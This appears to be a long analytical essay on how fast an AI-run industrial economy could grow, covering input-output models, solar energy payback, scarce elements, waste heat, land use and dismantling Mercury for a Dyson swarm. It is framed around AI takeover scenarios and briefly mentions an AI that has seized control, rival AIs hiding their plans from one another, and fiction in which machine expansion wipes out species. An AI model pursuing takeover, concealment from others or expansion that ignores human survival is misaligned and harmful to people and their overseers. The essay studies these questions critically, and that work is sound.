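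The tables record dollars, although growth depends on physical quantities. Price differences alone would not change the calculated growth rate, because if steel cost twice as much, each tonne would count for twice as many dollars as both an input and an output. But this works only if each dollar of an industry's output represents roughly the same thing. "Machinery" includes pumps and packing equipment as well as the tools that make advanced chips, and an automated economy would need these in different proportions. Profits can also distort the figures. If chipmakers earn much more on AI servers than they did on an average product in 2017, the model overstates the resources needed to make servers and so underestimates growth.

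The method has had some success. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy changed far less in those five years than it would if machinery rose from 1 to 17 per cent of output.

Fixed recipes are another simplification. In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026) studied changes in the mix of goods and services in American production. They found that firms cannot easily substitute one for the other when making materials and parts, but can do so more easily when making new capital. Fixed recipes are therefore more realistic for materials than for equipment, where they probably make growth look too slow. But substitution between such broad categories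 gives little idea of how easily aluminium could replace copper.

Grouping industries together can bias the result in either direction. When Binder uses 45 broad industries instead of 398, his estimate for the United States falls from 0.61 to 0.54. He thinks this is because the averages hide the industries that can reproduce fastest. If he is right, finer data would raise the estimate further.

Grouping industries broadly can also make the estimate too high by hiding a scarce input. The 2017 tables combine gold and silver mining with iron mining. One reader calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. In Binder's model, growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.64 if mines in this group need twenty times as much capital, but that test doesn't show what would happen if gold became a thousand times more expensive and iron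 did not. Manufacturers would use less gold, but they might still need some for electronics.

The capital data are coarser still, covering only about 70 industries. The detailed model therefore assigns chip plants the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although they are among the most expensive factories in the world. As a result, it could miss a chip shortage just as the 71-sector version could.

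The model also assumes perfect coordination, with every tonne of steel going where it adds most to growth. In the two-industry example, putting 100 machines in the wrong place cut growth from 40 to 15 per cent. A single AI with information from every factory might avoid many such mistakes, but competing AIs could find this harder, especially if they hid their plans from one another.

The largest assumption, which the transition model shares, is that capable robots already exist. Binder, commenting as djbinder, told a critic he was assuming that the research was complete and that the AI needed about as much computing as a human brain. He accepted that growth could be much slower if the AI needed a thousand times as much, but expected costs to fall before long. At a thousand times the computing, replacing each dollar of yearly labour would take about $50 worth of data centre, so it would be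 cheaper to keep employing people, which an AI that had lost its human workforce could not do.

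## Energy, materials and heat limits on Earth

In Binder's model of the American economy, switching to solar power cut the growth rate by more than a third. Panels and power lines take a lot of energy to make, and the economy has to supply that energy itself.

A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its payback time is ten days. If the entire output goes into making more panels, capacity grows by a tenth a day and doubles in about seven days (0.693 × 10). In general, if the payback time is *T*, then

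*g* ≤ 1/*T*

An economy that depends on these panels cannot keep growing faster than this, however cheap its labour and machines are. It would grow more slowly, since it would need some of the power for other things.

Binder calculated a similar payback time for each industry in the American input-output tables. For steel, it is how long a mill must run to make all the steel needed for another mill, including the steel its suppliers use. He assumed robot workers, round-the-clock production and no offices. Steel takes about 19 days and machine tools about 29, but electricity takes 1.6 years if it comes from today's solar farms. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. Including the needs of every other industry lowers the maximum to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. The same economy could grow at 1.15 a year on today's mix of fuels. Neither rate allows for construction delays.

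### A solar system that repays its energy in ten days

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to keep them working outdoors for 25 years, far longer than a fast-growing economy would need. In the fourth part of his series, Binder therefore designs a complete power system that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than a glass module. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll the film and staple it to the ground. Batteries would store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium cables on steel towers would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

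Building this system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. Nearly two thirds of the construction energy goes into cables, converters and towers, and only about a sixth into panels, so this time depends heavily on transmission distance. It is about four days with factories next to the panels and 28 days with 3,000 kilometres of transmission.

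More efficient smelters and chemical plants could cut the ten days to between three and four, but no further, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. The design is fast mainly because it uses so little material.

If factories cost nothing, a ten-day payback would let the system double every week. But factories take energy to build as well. An aluminium smelting cell embodies 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules) of energy and turns out aluminium embodying about 62 terajoules a year, so it has to run for 16 days to match what went into it. Over decades of use this cost would be negligible. In an economy growing at a rate *g*, however, the average factory is only 1/*g* old, so it has made much less to spread the cost over. Binder adds up the cost for 36 processes and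 finds, with time measured in days,

*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time without factories, and 154*g* is what the factories add. Solving for *g* gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder also tries designs without storage or long-distance lines, and adds up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain. Across these variants, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

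Claude helped with the design and estimated the factories' size and construction time, so these figures need an independent check. Binder checks them by assuming that the factories and their suppliers have as much equipment as American industry has today. The system then doubles in 32 days instead of 13, before allowing for delays.

Other assumptions are harder to check. Nobody has deployed this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale. One battery catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. A simpler catalyst would reduce the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 per cent. The design also needs sunny sites, plenty of robots and, according to Binder, perhaps decades of engineering advances.

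If the system lasted a year, replacing it annually would take only about 3 per cent of its output once growth stopped. But if the replacements stopped for a year, the economy would lose nearly all its power.

The range of ten days to a month limits how fast the energy sector could grow, but the rest of the economy might grow much more slowly. In the American tables, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but he leaves open whether vehicles, robots and chips would. Those products have the longest supply chains, and nobody has produced a comparable estimate for them. A doubling time of about a year for the whole economy is therefore much better supported than one of a few weeks.

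### Comparisons with living things

Many organisms copy themselves faster than any factory could. Some bacteria double in hours, and in good conditions fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought compares robots to animals with brains, which can act on what they sense, rather than to bacteria, which may be too simple to build complicated machines. Using rats as the cautious comparison, it concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

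*AI 2027* suggests that machines could do even better than organisms, because an organism has to carry everything it needs to reproduce in one body, while an economy can divide the work among specialised machines. In its example, an engineered alga doubles twice a day, and other engineered species eat it and turn it into useful products, which supply floating factories. At that rate, a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre across could multiply to cover the oceans in about 82 doublings, or 41 days. But algae in the sea usually run out of nutrients such as nitrogen or iron long before that.

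These examples show that physics and chemistry allow a system to gather energy and materials and copy itself within hours, but not that a system that makes steel, motors and chips could do the same. A rat produces only other rats, and it eats grain that took months to grow, so the six-week figure leaves out most of its supply chain. Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight and dissolved minerals. But as Binder points out, they cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances.

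In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI accepts biological growth as an existence proof but considers it weak evidence on its own, since people can always argue for a different organism and the choice greatly affects the result. Flies, for example, double several times faster than rats. Epoch AI prefers exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a future technology could do before anyone can build it. The only public example it knows of that also specifies what the AI can do is Binder's solar design.

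The argument for going from small organisms to nanotechnology is that smaller things are quicker to build, because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material faster relative to their weight. Forethought expects designers to keep shrinking machines until microscopic ones can build almost anything. Such machines would also have to stop copying themselves at some point and make something useful, either through built-in behavior or on instructions from an AI. The surface-area argument is a reason to expect small machines to be fast, but it doesn't show how to design one.

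Microscopic machines would still need energy. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can store, and nanotechnology would not change that. Binder thinks an economy of microscopic machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would take weeks to double. If the machines did all their work where the sunlight fell, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

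Forethought also estimates how fast robots might be doubling by the time sunlight limited their numbers. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each used as much power as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots ever made, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. If the cost of robots halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall about a thousandfold, from a year to less than nine hours.

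This extrapolation goes too far. Five per cent of the sunlight is 10,000 terawatts, more than Binder expects from panels on all the land, and the robots would leave no power for mines or smelters. The doubling time is also shorter than the energy limit allows. Even with no cables or batteries and every material made at the thermodynamic minimum, Binder's panels would take nearly a day to double, before counting the energy that goes into factories. Forethought's cautious version, in which costs halve every five doublings, gives a doubling time of a few days. The energy limit allows this, but the estimate still depends on costs falling at the same pace through 30 doublings.

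### Elements that would run short

Binder compares the amounts of material in his solar power system with known deposits. Reserves are deposits that mining companies could work profitably today, while resources also include deposits that might become worth mining. All quantities in the table are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | For 1,000 terawatts | For all land (6,000 terawatts) | Reserves | Resources |
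| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | No figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | No figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 2,000 or more |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more |

Caesium and iodine, both used in perovskite solar cells, would run short first, before power reached 100 terawatts. Machines could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder expects that cells without caesium are possible.

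Tin and nickel reserves would run out at around 500 terawatts. The design uses tin in a layer that draws current out of the cell, though laboratory cells often use titanium dioxide there. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries. Without batteries, the 1,000-kilometre system would take 12.3 days instead of 10.4 to generate as much energy as was used to build it, and industry would have to stop every night.

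Copper would be a more serious problem. Binder's figures suggest that reserves would run out at about 1,100 terawatts and known resources at about 1,700, when panels covered less than 30 per cent of the land, although he writes that copper would start to run short only once they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. Making it takes about twice as much energy per kilogram, but half the weight carries the same current, so the energy payback time would hardly change.

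In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. The table mostly supports him, since carbon, iron and aluminium are plentiful and the scarce elements could probably be replaced. But it covers only the power system, and the factories, robots and computers that used the power would need copper and nickel too. The system also has to replace everything each year, so recycling would have to lose very little material. If it lost 5 per cent of the copper each time, a system covering all the land would need about 260 million tonnes of new copper a year, more than a quarter of today's reserves.

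### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface of area *A* radiates at absolute temperature *T*, where σ is a constant:

*P* = σ*AT*^4

If the Earth has to get rid of more heat, its temperature rises until it radiates enough. Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a small increase in heat requires only about a quarter as large an increase in temperature:

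Δ*T*/*T* ≈ ¼ × Δ*P*/*P*

The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Adding another 1 per cent, or about 1,200 terawatts, of heat would raise the planet's absolute temperature by a quarter of 1 per cent. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C), so the surface would warm by about 0.7 °C if it warmed in proportion to the planet as a whole.

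If fusion reactors released 6,000 terawatts of heat, as much power as Binder's panels would produce covering all the land, they would add heat equal to about 5 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. This would raise the absolute temperature by about 1.2 per cent, or 3.5 °C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. If these effects amplified the warming as much as climate scientists expect for carbon dioxide, it would eventually reach about 9 °C.

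The heat would be greater still if the economy needed 6,000 terawatts of electricity. Present-day fission plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so they would release 18,000 terawatts of heat and warm the Earth by about 10 °C, even without feedbacks that amplify the warming.

Fusion would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in the oceans, fusion could release 6,000 terawatts for more than 80 million years. At that rate, today's fission reactors would use up all known uranium resources in eleven days.

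Solar power is different because the sunlight was already reaching the Earth and most of it would have become heat anyway. A panel warms the planet only if it absorbs more light than the ground it covers. Dark forest reflects perhaps 15 per cent of sunlight and a panel perhaps 10, so a panel over forest adds little heat. But pale desert sand can reflect 35 per cent. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, a square metre of panel there would add 50 watts of heat while delivering 40 watts of electricity. A perfectly efficient fusion reactor would add only 40 watts of heat for the same electricity.

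If land reflects about a quarter of sunlight on average, covering all of it with such panels would add roughly 4,500 terawatts of heat and warm the Earth by about 2.6 °C before climate feedbacks amplified the warming. Panels that reflected the wavelengths they could not use would add less heat. Heat would therefore still limit energy use with solar power, but at a higher level.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if the world's energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use alone, which they put at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. They also start from about 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, although the surface is warmer. Starting from the surface temperature would halve the heat needed, but bring the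 date forward by only about five years.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the oceans boiled. Machines could tolerate more heat than people, although chips and power stations would become harder to cool. An AI could also offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight into space, so the limit is less rigid than Nachtrieb and Smith suggest.

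### Land, farming and wildlife

At 40 watts per square metre, 100 terawatts of solar power would need 2.5 million square kilometres of panels, a little over a quarter of the area of the Sahara. Generating 1,000 terawatts would need 25 million square kilometres, which is more than the world's cropland (about 16 million). An AI that chose the sunniest sites would probably start with deserts, so farmers might lose little land until power reached several hundred terawatts. After that, panels would cover the remaining land quickly. If their area doubled every year, they would go from covering half of the world's land to covering all of it in one year.

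Plants could not grow under the panels, so people and animals would starve unless they had another source of food. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy grows too fast to avoid pollution, and by 2035 many species survive only as genomes in a memory bank. This is fiction, but an industry of that size could have such an effect even if the AIs running it had no ill will towards living things.

The panels would also pollute. Their perovskite contains lead, and a system covering all the land would hold about 360 million tonnes of lead in thin plastic films that last a year. The same system would contain 22 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in plastic. If that carbon came from fossil fuels and the machines burned the old panels, each yearly replacement would release about 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice what human activity emits in a year. Copper mines now process about 200 tonnes of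 rock for each tonne of metal, so supplying the copper for 1,000 terawatts would require digging up about 177 billion tonnes.

Protecting some of the land would delay an AI's expansion only slightly. Leaving all cropland free of solar panels would reduce the maximum solar output by about 11 per cent, which is about two months' growth in an economy that doubles every year. Leaving half of all land free would mean a delay of one year. Whether an AI would accept even a short delay depends on its goals.

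### How soon growth would meet the limits

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that fundamental physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs, are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century because the economy is still so far from them. If energy use grew at 30 per cent a year, the rate at which they call growth explosive, it would take about 22 years to go from today's 18 terawatts to 6,000. So explosive growth could begin and continue for two decades before it used up the land, though growth at the speeds in the takeover scenarios would use it up much sooner.

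| Energy use | If it doubles every month | Every year | Every 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 terawatts of solar power, with caesium and iodine reserves gone | 2.5 months | 2.5 years | 49 years |
| 1,000 terawatts of solar power, with tin and nickel reserves gone | 6 months | 6 years | 116 years |
| 1,700 terawatts of heat from fusion or fission, enough for 1 °C of warming | 7 months | 7 years | 131 years |
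| 6,000 terawatts of solar power, with panels on all land | 8 months | 8 years | 168 years |
| 220,000 terawatts of heat from fusion or fission, enough to boil water at the surface | 14 months | 14 years | 272 years |

The two rows on heat show when the economy would release enough heat to cause that much warming, before any amplification. The warming would come later, because the oceans take time to heat up. Even if all the heat from 6,000 terawatts of fusion went into the top 70 metres of the ocean, it would warm that layer by less than 2 °C in a year. An economy that doubled every month could therefore pass the level at which the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable before the surface had warmed noticeably. At one doubling a year, the warming would follow the release of heat more closely, and an AI that needed a cool planet would have some years to slow down or start reflecting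 sunlight.

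## Expansion into the solar system

An industry that doubled every year would cover all the Earth's land with solar panels in about eight years. To keep growing after that, it would have to collect sunlight somewhere else. A panel orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance receives 1,361 watts per square metre without interruption, nearly seven times the average on the ground. At Mercury's distance, it would receive over 9,000.

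Moving industry into space would also ease the heat problem. On Earth, every factory warms the same planet, but a panel in orbit radiates heat into space from both sides. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it would settle at about 58 °C, and adding more panels would not change that temperature until they began to block one another's heat from escaping.

Compared with what the Earth has, the solar system offers far more energy than solid matter. According to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016), the solar system has billions of times the resources of one planet. That is about right for energy, since the Sun emits some three billion times what the Earth absorbs. But the whole asteroid belt has only about a thirtieth of the Moon's mass. All the planets together have about 450 times the Earth's mass, and most of that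 is gas in Jupiter and Saturn.

### The cost of leaving a planet

Escaping the gravity of a planet or moon takes ½*v*² of energy per kilogram, where *v* is the escape speed. This is 63 megajoules on Earth, 9 on Mercury and just under 3 on the Moon. Even Earth's figure is only 17 kilowatt-hours, or about two dollars' worth of electricity.

Rockets cost far more than that because they have to carry their propellant. If a rocket must change its speed by Δ*v* and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, then

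starting mass / final mass = e^(Δ*v*/*u*)

Metzger and his co-authors, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, calculate the propellant a fleet would need to carry 72 tons of machinery from the Moon to Ceres, the largest asteroid. The ships would need to change speed by 9.5 kilometres a second, about as much as a rocket needs to reach low orbit from the ground. They would burn about 1,400 tons of hydrogen and oxygen, or nearly 20 tons for each ton of cargo.

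Landing cargo on the Moon is also expensive. Each kilogram landed requires launching about four kilograms to low Earth orbit. At prices from around 2012, roughly $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, launch alone would cost about $40,000 per kilogram landed.

A factory on the Moon or Mercury could avoid most of this. Without air in the way, a track called a mass driver could accelerate cargo to escape speed magnetically, without propellant. Most proposals therefore send a small amount of machinery from Earth and make the rest from local rock.

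### NASA's self-copying factory

A 1980 NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil and feed it to a chemical plant. Other machines turn the products into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The finished factory is 120 metres across, uses 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tons of its own components a year.

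The team chose the factory's mass and copying time rather than deriving them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the team chose 100 tons because it seemed a credible load for NASA to land and earlier studies had reached similar figures. Adding up the parts of the design gave a mass of 63 to 146 tons and a power requirement of 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The chosen values fall within those ranges, but the calculation could not have ruled out a copying time of two or three years.

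Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years, but their table counts these as working years, each of which takes two calendar years, so reaching that output would take twenty calendar years. By then, the table shows 512 factories making 51,200 tons a year if each factory builds its copy alone, or 12,367 factories making 1.2 million tons a year if all existing factories work together on each new one. The million-ton figure assumes they work together, in which case output doubles about every 17 months.

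These figures hold only if the factory makes everything it needs. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. Pre-1980 studies of lunar industry found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable, with Earth supplying the rest, mostly light items such as electronics and precision instruments. Even at 96 per cent, a factory with an output of a million tons a year would need 40,000 tons a year landed from Earth.

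Metzger and his colleagues write that the NASA design did not attempt full closure, but Freitas, who worked on it, disagrees. He and Merkle say the goal was 100 per cent closure of materials, parts and energy, and that the team removed exotic elements from the design to achieve it. The seed included a seven-ton chip factory. Today a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs at least about 150 tons, so the lunar factory would have to use much cruder chips. Freitas and Gilbreath themselves say nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

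Other groups proposed faster copying with more help from Earth. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a 37-ton lunar base whose machine shop copies the main equipment in 90 days. In that time, the base's six-ton chemical plant supplies 23 tons of aluminium, iron and silicon. This is less than the weight of the base, so either the copies omit much of it or some of their mass comes from elsewhere.

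### Starting with cruder machines

Instead of a complete factory, Metzger and his colleagues would first send 7.7 tons of equipment, consisting of diggers, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers, a machine that makes solar cells and three humanoid robots. This equipment builds a second generation that is two and a half times as heavy because its alloys are poor. Over six generations, the industry gradually regains modern technology. The third generation makes 90 per cent of its electronics locally, the fourth 95, the fifth 99 and the sixth all of them.

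If each generation of machines takes two years, the plan produces 40,000 tons of equipment and up to 100,000 robots from 41 tons landed on the Moon. If manufacturing runs at half speed, Earth has to send 12 tons, but the industry reaches only 156 tons and 60 robots. Launching the 12 tons into low Earth orbit would have cost about $0.5 billion at 2012 prices, excluding the landers, the development of the machines and the wages of the people who would operate them remotely until they could work alone.

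The result depends heavily on how quickly the machines produce parts relative to their own weight. In the model, each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. Metzger and his colleagues also say that a 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 per cent of the time, could print its own weight in about three months, but at that rate it would take about six. They suggest casting most parts in moulds, which would be much faster than printing them.

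Away from the lunar poles, the industry would have enough sunlight to work only 40 per cent of the month instead of 70, which would reduce its final size more than tenfold.

Unlike the planners of 2012, an AI that had taken over would not need human operators on Earth, and it could begin with far more than 41 tons. Better control would not make printers faster or lengthen the lunar day, though. Metzger and his colleagues also assume the plan's later growth rate. They triple the industry's energy use each year, so that it doubles every seven and a half months, and find that it exceeds that of the United States within 11 years.

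They also warn that the first nation to build such an industry would keep its lead, since it and its rivals would all grow exponentially and the resources of space would last a long time. The same reasoning would give rival AIs a motive to land the first seed early, even if it was inefficient.

### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known schedule for building one, with the aim of powering the launch of probes to other galaxies. It proposes using Mercury as raw material.

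In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power the mining of rock and its launch into space. Other machines there turn the rock into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so that more rock can be mined and launched. The scenario assumes that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors arrives as usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching. It also assumes that half of the planet's mass is suitable for collectors, and that processing the material and putting it in the right orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

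Their finished swarm has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms over that area gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The Sun provides easily enough energy to dismantle Mercury. Separating all of the planet's matter against its own gravity takes 1.80 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. With the assumed losses, a complete swarm could supply that energy in about 40 hours.

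The growth of the swarm can also be checked by hand. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector receives 9,159 watts, and about 305 of these go into launching. To make another square metre, the machines have to lift 7.84 kilograms, because half of the rock is waste. At 9 megajoules a kilogram, that takes 2.7 days. A collector can therefore lift the material for its own replacement about 137 times a year, but none of that material becomes a working collector for five years. With area *A* and time in years,

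d*A*/d*t* = 137 × *A*(*t* − 5)

In the long run, this doubles the swarm's area about every eight months. Starting from one square kilometre, the last of the planet's material would be launched after about 35 years, reasonably close to the published figure of 31 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following times.

| Assumption | Years to lift the material |
| --- | --- |
| As in Armstrong and Sandberg | 35 |
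| Half as much of the power goes into launching | 40 |
| The machines start with 1,000 square kilometres | 28 |
| Processing takes one year | 10 |
| Processing takes six months | 6 |
| Collectors weigh 10 grams per square metre | 15 |

Processing time is the most important assumption, but Armstrong and Sandberg don't show how they arrived at five years. They call the figure conservative because it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit, but it has to cover refining, manufacturing and transport by machines that do not exist yet. The calculation leaves out the mines, refineries and launchers on the planet, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. If this equipment took a year to double, the 55 doublings from one square kilometre to a full swarm would take 55 years.

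### Melting the launch site

The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, raises a more serious objection. Most of the power sent to Mercury would become heat, which the planet could lose only by radiating it from its surface. If the Sun's whole output went to Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000.

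The figure of 97,000 kelvin is too high because, with the five-year delay, less than 1 per cent of the swarm would be working when the last rock left the planet. But in the calculation above, even that would heat the surface to around 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Launchers standing on the planet therefore could not meet the 31-year schedule.

If the machines limited their power to keep the surface at a fixed temperature, the Stefan–Boltzmann law would determine how long the work took. The times in the table are based on the generous assumption that as much power goes into launching as turns into heat. If only a tenth of the power went into launching, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, each of these times would be about nine times as long.

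| Surface temperature | Whole planet | Enough for collectors of 10 grams per square metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 57 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 4 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 3 months |

Lighter collectors are the best answer to the objection. At 10 grams per square metre, a full swarm would need only about 0.25 per cent of Mercury, even if half the rock was waste. Armstrong and Sandberg already suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. An iron film this thin would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, leaving only about 2 grams for the frame. Binder's plastic panels for use on Earth weigh ten times as much as the collectors in the table.

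The machines could also build only part of the swarm. Capturing a tenth of the Sun's light would take a tenth of the material, so at 1,000 kelvin the 57 years would fall to about six. The economy would still have about two trillion times the energy the world uses now, and its growth would have to stop only about three doublings sooner than with a full swarm.

Smaller bodies could be dismantled faster because they are easier to cool. For bodies of equal density, the energy needed to pull one apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, but its surface area rises only with the square. At the same temperature, a body a tenth as wide as Mercury could be dismantled a thousand times faster. The asteroid belt contains enough mass for a very light swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, although the machines would have to move the material much closer in.

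The collectors would also get hot. A single flat collector at Mercury's distance would reach about 260 °C if it turned all the light it absorbed into heat. A complete swarm there would reach about 360 °C, because its heat could escape only outwards. At the Earth's distance, a complete swarm would stay near 120 °C but need almost seven times the area. Builders would have to choose between electronics that tolerate heat and a much larger swarm.

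### Trillions of tons by 2035

In *AI 2027*, the machines begin spreading through the solar system after mid-2030 and have trillions of tons of planetary material in orbit around the Sun by 2035. Energy alone would not rule this out. Lifting a trillion tons from the Earth takes 6.3 × 10^22 joules, which solar panels covering all of Earth's land could supply in four months with no losses. At 10% efficiency, this would take a little over three years. Lifting the same mass from Mercury would take about a seventh as much energy.

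Rockets would be a poor way to lift a trillion tons of cargo from Earth. Even a single-stage hydrogen-oxygen rocket with no mass of its own would use more than seven trillion tons of propellant to put that much into low orbit. The builders would need either electric launchers on an airless body or a new way of leaving Earth.

Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory by comparing its floor area with the Empire State Building's. Their figures imply about 600,000 tons, so the factory makes roughly two and a half times its own weight in cars each year. At that rate, making a trillion tons of satellites in four years would take factories weighing 100 billion tons, plus the mines and power stations to supply them.

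If the AI began with a million tons of machinery in space in mid-2030, it would need about 17 doublings to reach that size by the start of 2035, or about one every three months. That would still leave no time for four years of full production. If the machinery doubled every seven or eight months, the pace *AI 2027* suggests for later growth on Earth, the AI would need to start with roughly 700 million tons already in space.

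Cruder satellites would be easier to build, since rolled foil takes less work to make than a car. But with a one-year doubling time, the best-supported estimate for a machine economy on Earth, trillions of tons of satellites probably could not be built until the 2040s or later.

### Collisions and orbital stability

*Megastructures* (2025), an article on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, reports on a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who points out that a swarm surrounding the Sun needs many members in orbits tilted at a wide range of angles, and that such swarms have trouble lasting. Orbits at the same distance but with different tilts must cross.

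Without steering, each collector would hit another after roughly the time of one orbit divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a swarm at Mercury's distance covering a tenth of the sky, that would be about two and a half years. Collectors meeting at right angles there would collide at 67 kilometres a second, with each kilogram carrying more than 500 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The fragments would then hit other collectors.

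Armstrong and Sandberg reply that engineers have already proposed workable arrangements of orbits, and that the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. The builders could also place the orbits at slightly different distances from the Sun so that none crossed. Very light collectors could steer by tilting in the sunlight. The pressure of sunlight on a 10-gram mirror cancels about 15 per cent of the Sun's gravity.

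These measures should work while someone maintains the swarm. If control fails, the danger grows because the planets' gravity would gradually shift the orbits. A war between AIs could also destroy a swarm quickly, since a few broken collectors might start a chain of collisions.

### Testing machines that nobody has run

All these schedules assume that the machines already work. According to Epoch AI, researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has estimated how much work a capable AI would need to develop a particular technology. It calls Armstrong and Sandberg's study a striking example of exploratory engineering and proposes repeating such work with explicit assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AIs.

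An AI could do much of the testing on Earth, in vacuum chambers filled with imitation lunar soil. The Moon would also be convenient for testing, because spacecraft can reach it in a few days and radio signals return in under three seconds. Testing on Mercury would be much harder. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese spacecraft, left Earth in 2018 and should enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026. No spacecraft has yet landed there intact. More powerful engines could shorten the journey to months, but every fault that appeared only on Mercury could still add months to the schedule.

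Faults would also spread as the factories copied themselves. If the machines doubled in number every year and a bearing wore out after three years, there would be eight times as many machines by the time the first one failed, all with the same bearing. A careful AI would therefore run the first few generations slowly. Two years of extra testing at the start would delay the finished swarm by only about two years, which could be well worth it.

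*Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal summary of the NASA study, considered what engineers would need to develop for such missions to become feasible by the end of the twentieth century. Twenty-five years after that date, nobody has tried to land a seed factory. The estimates of copying time are therefore untested, though the lack of attempts is little evidence about what a much more capable AI could do.

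### Rockets and orbital data centres today

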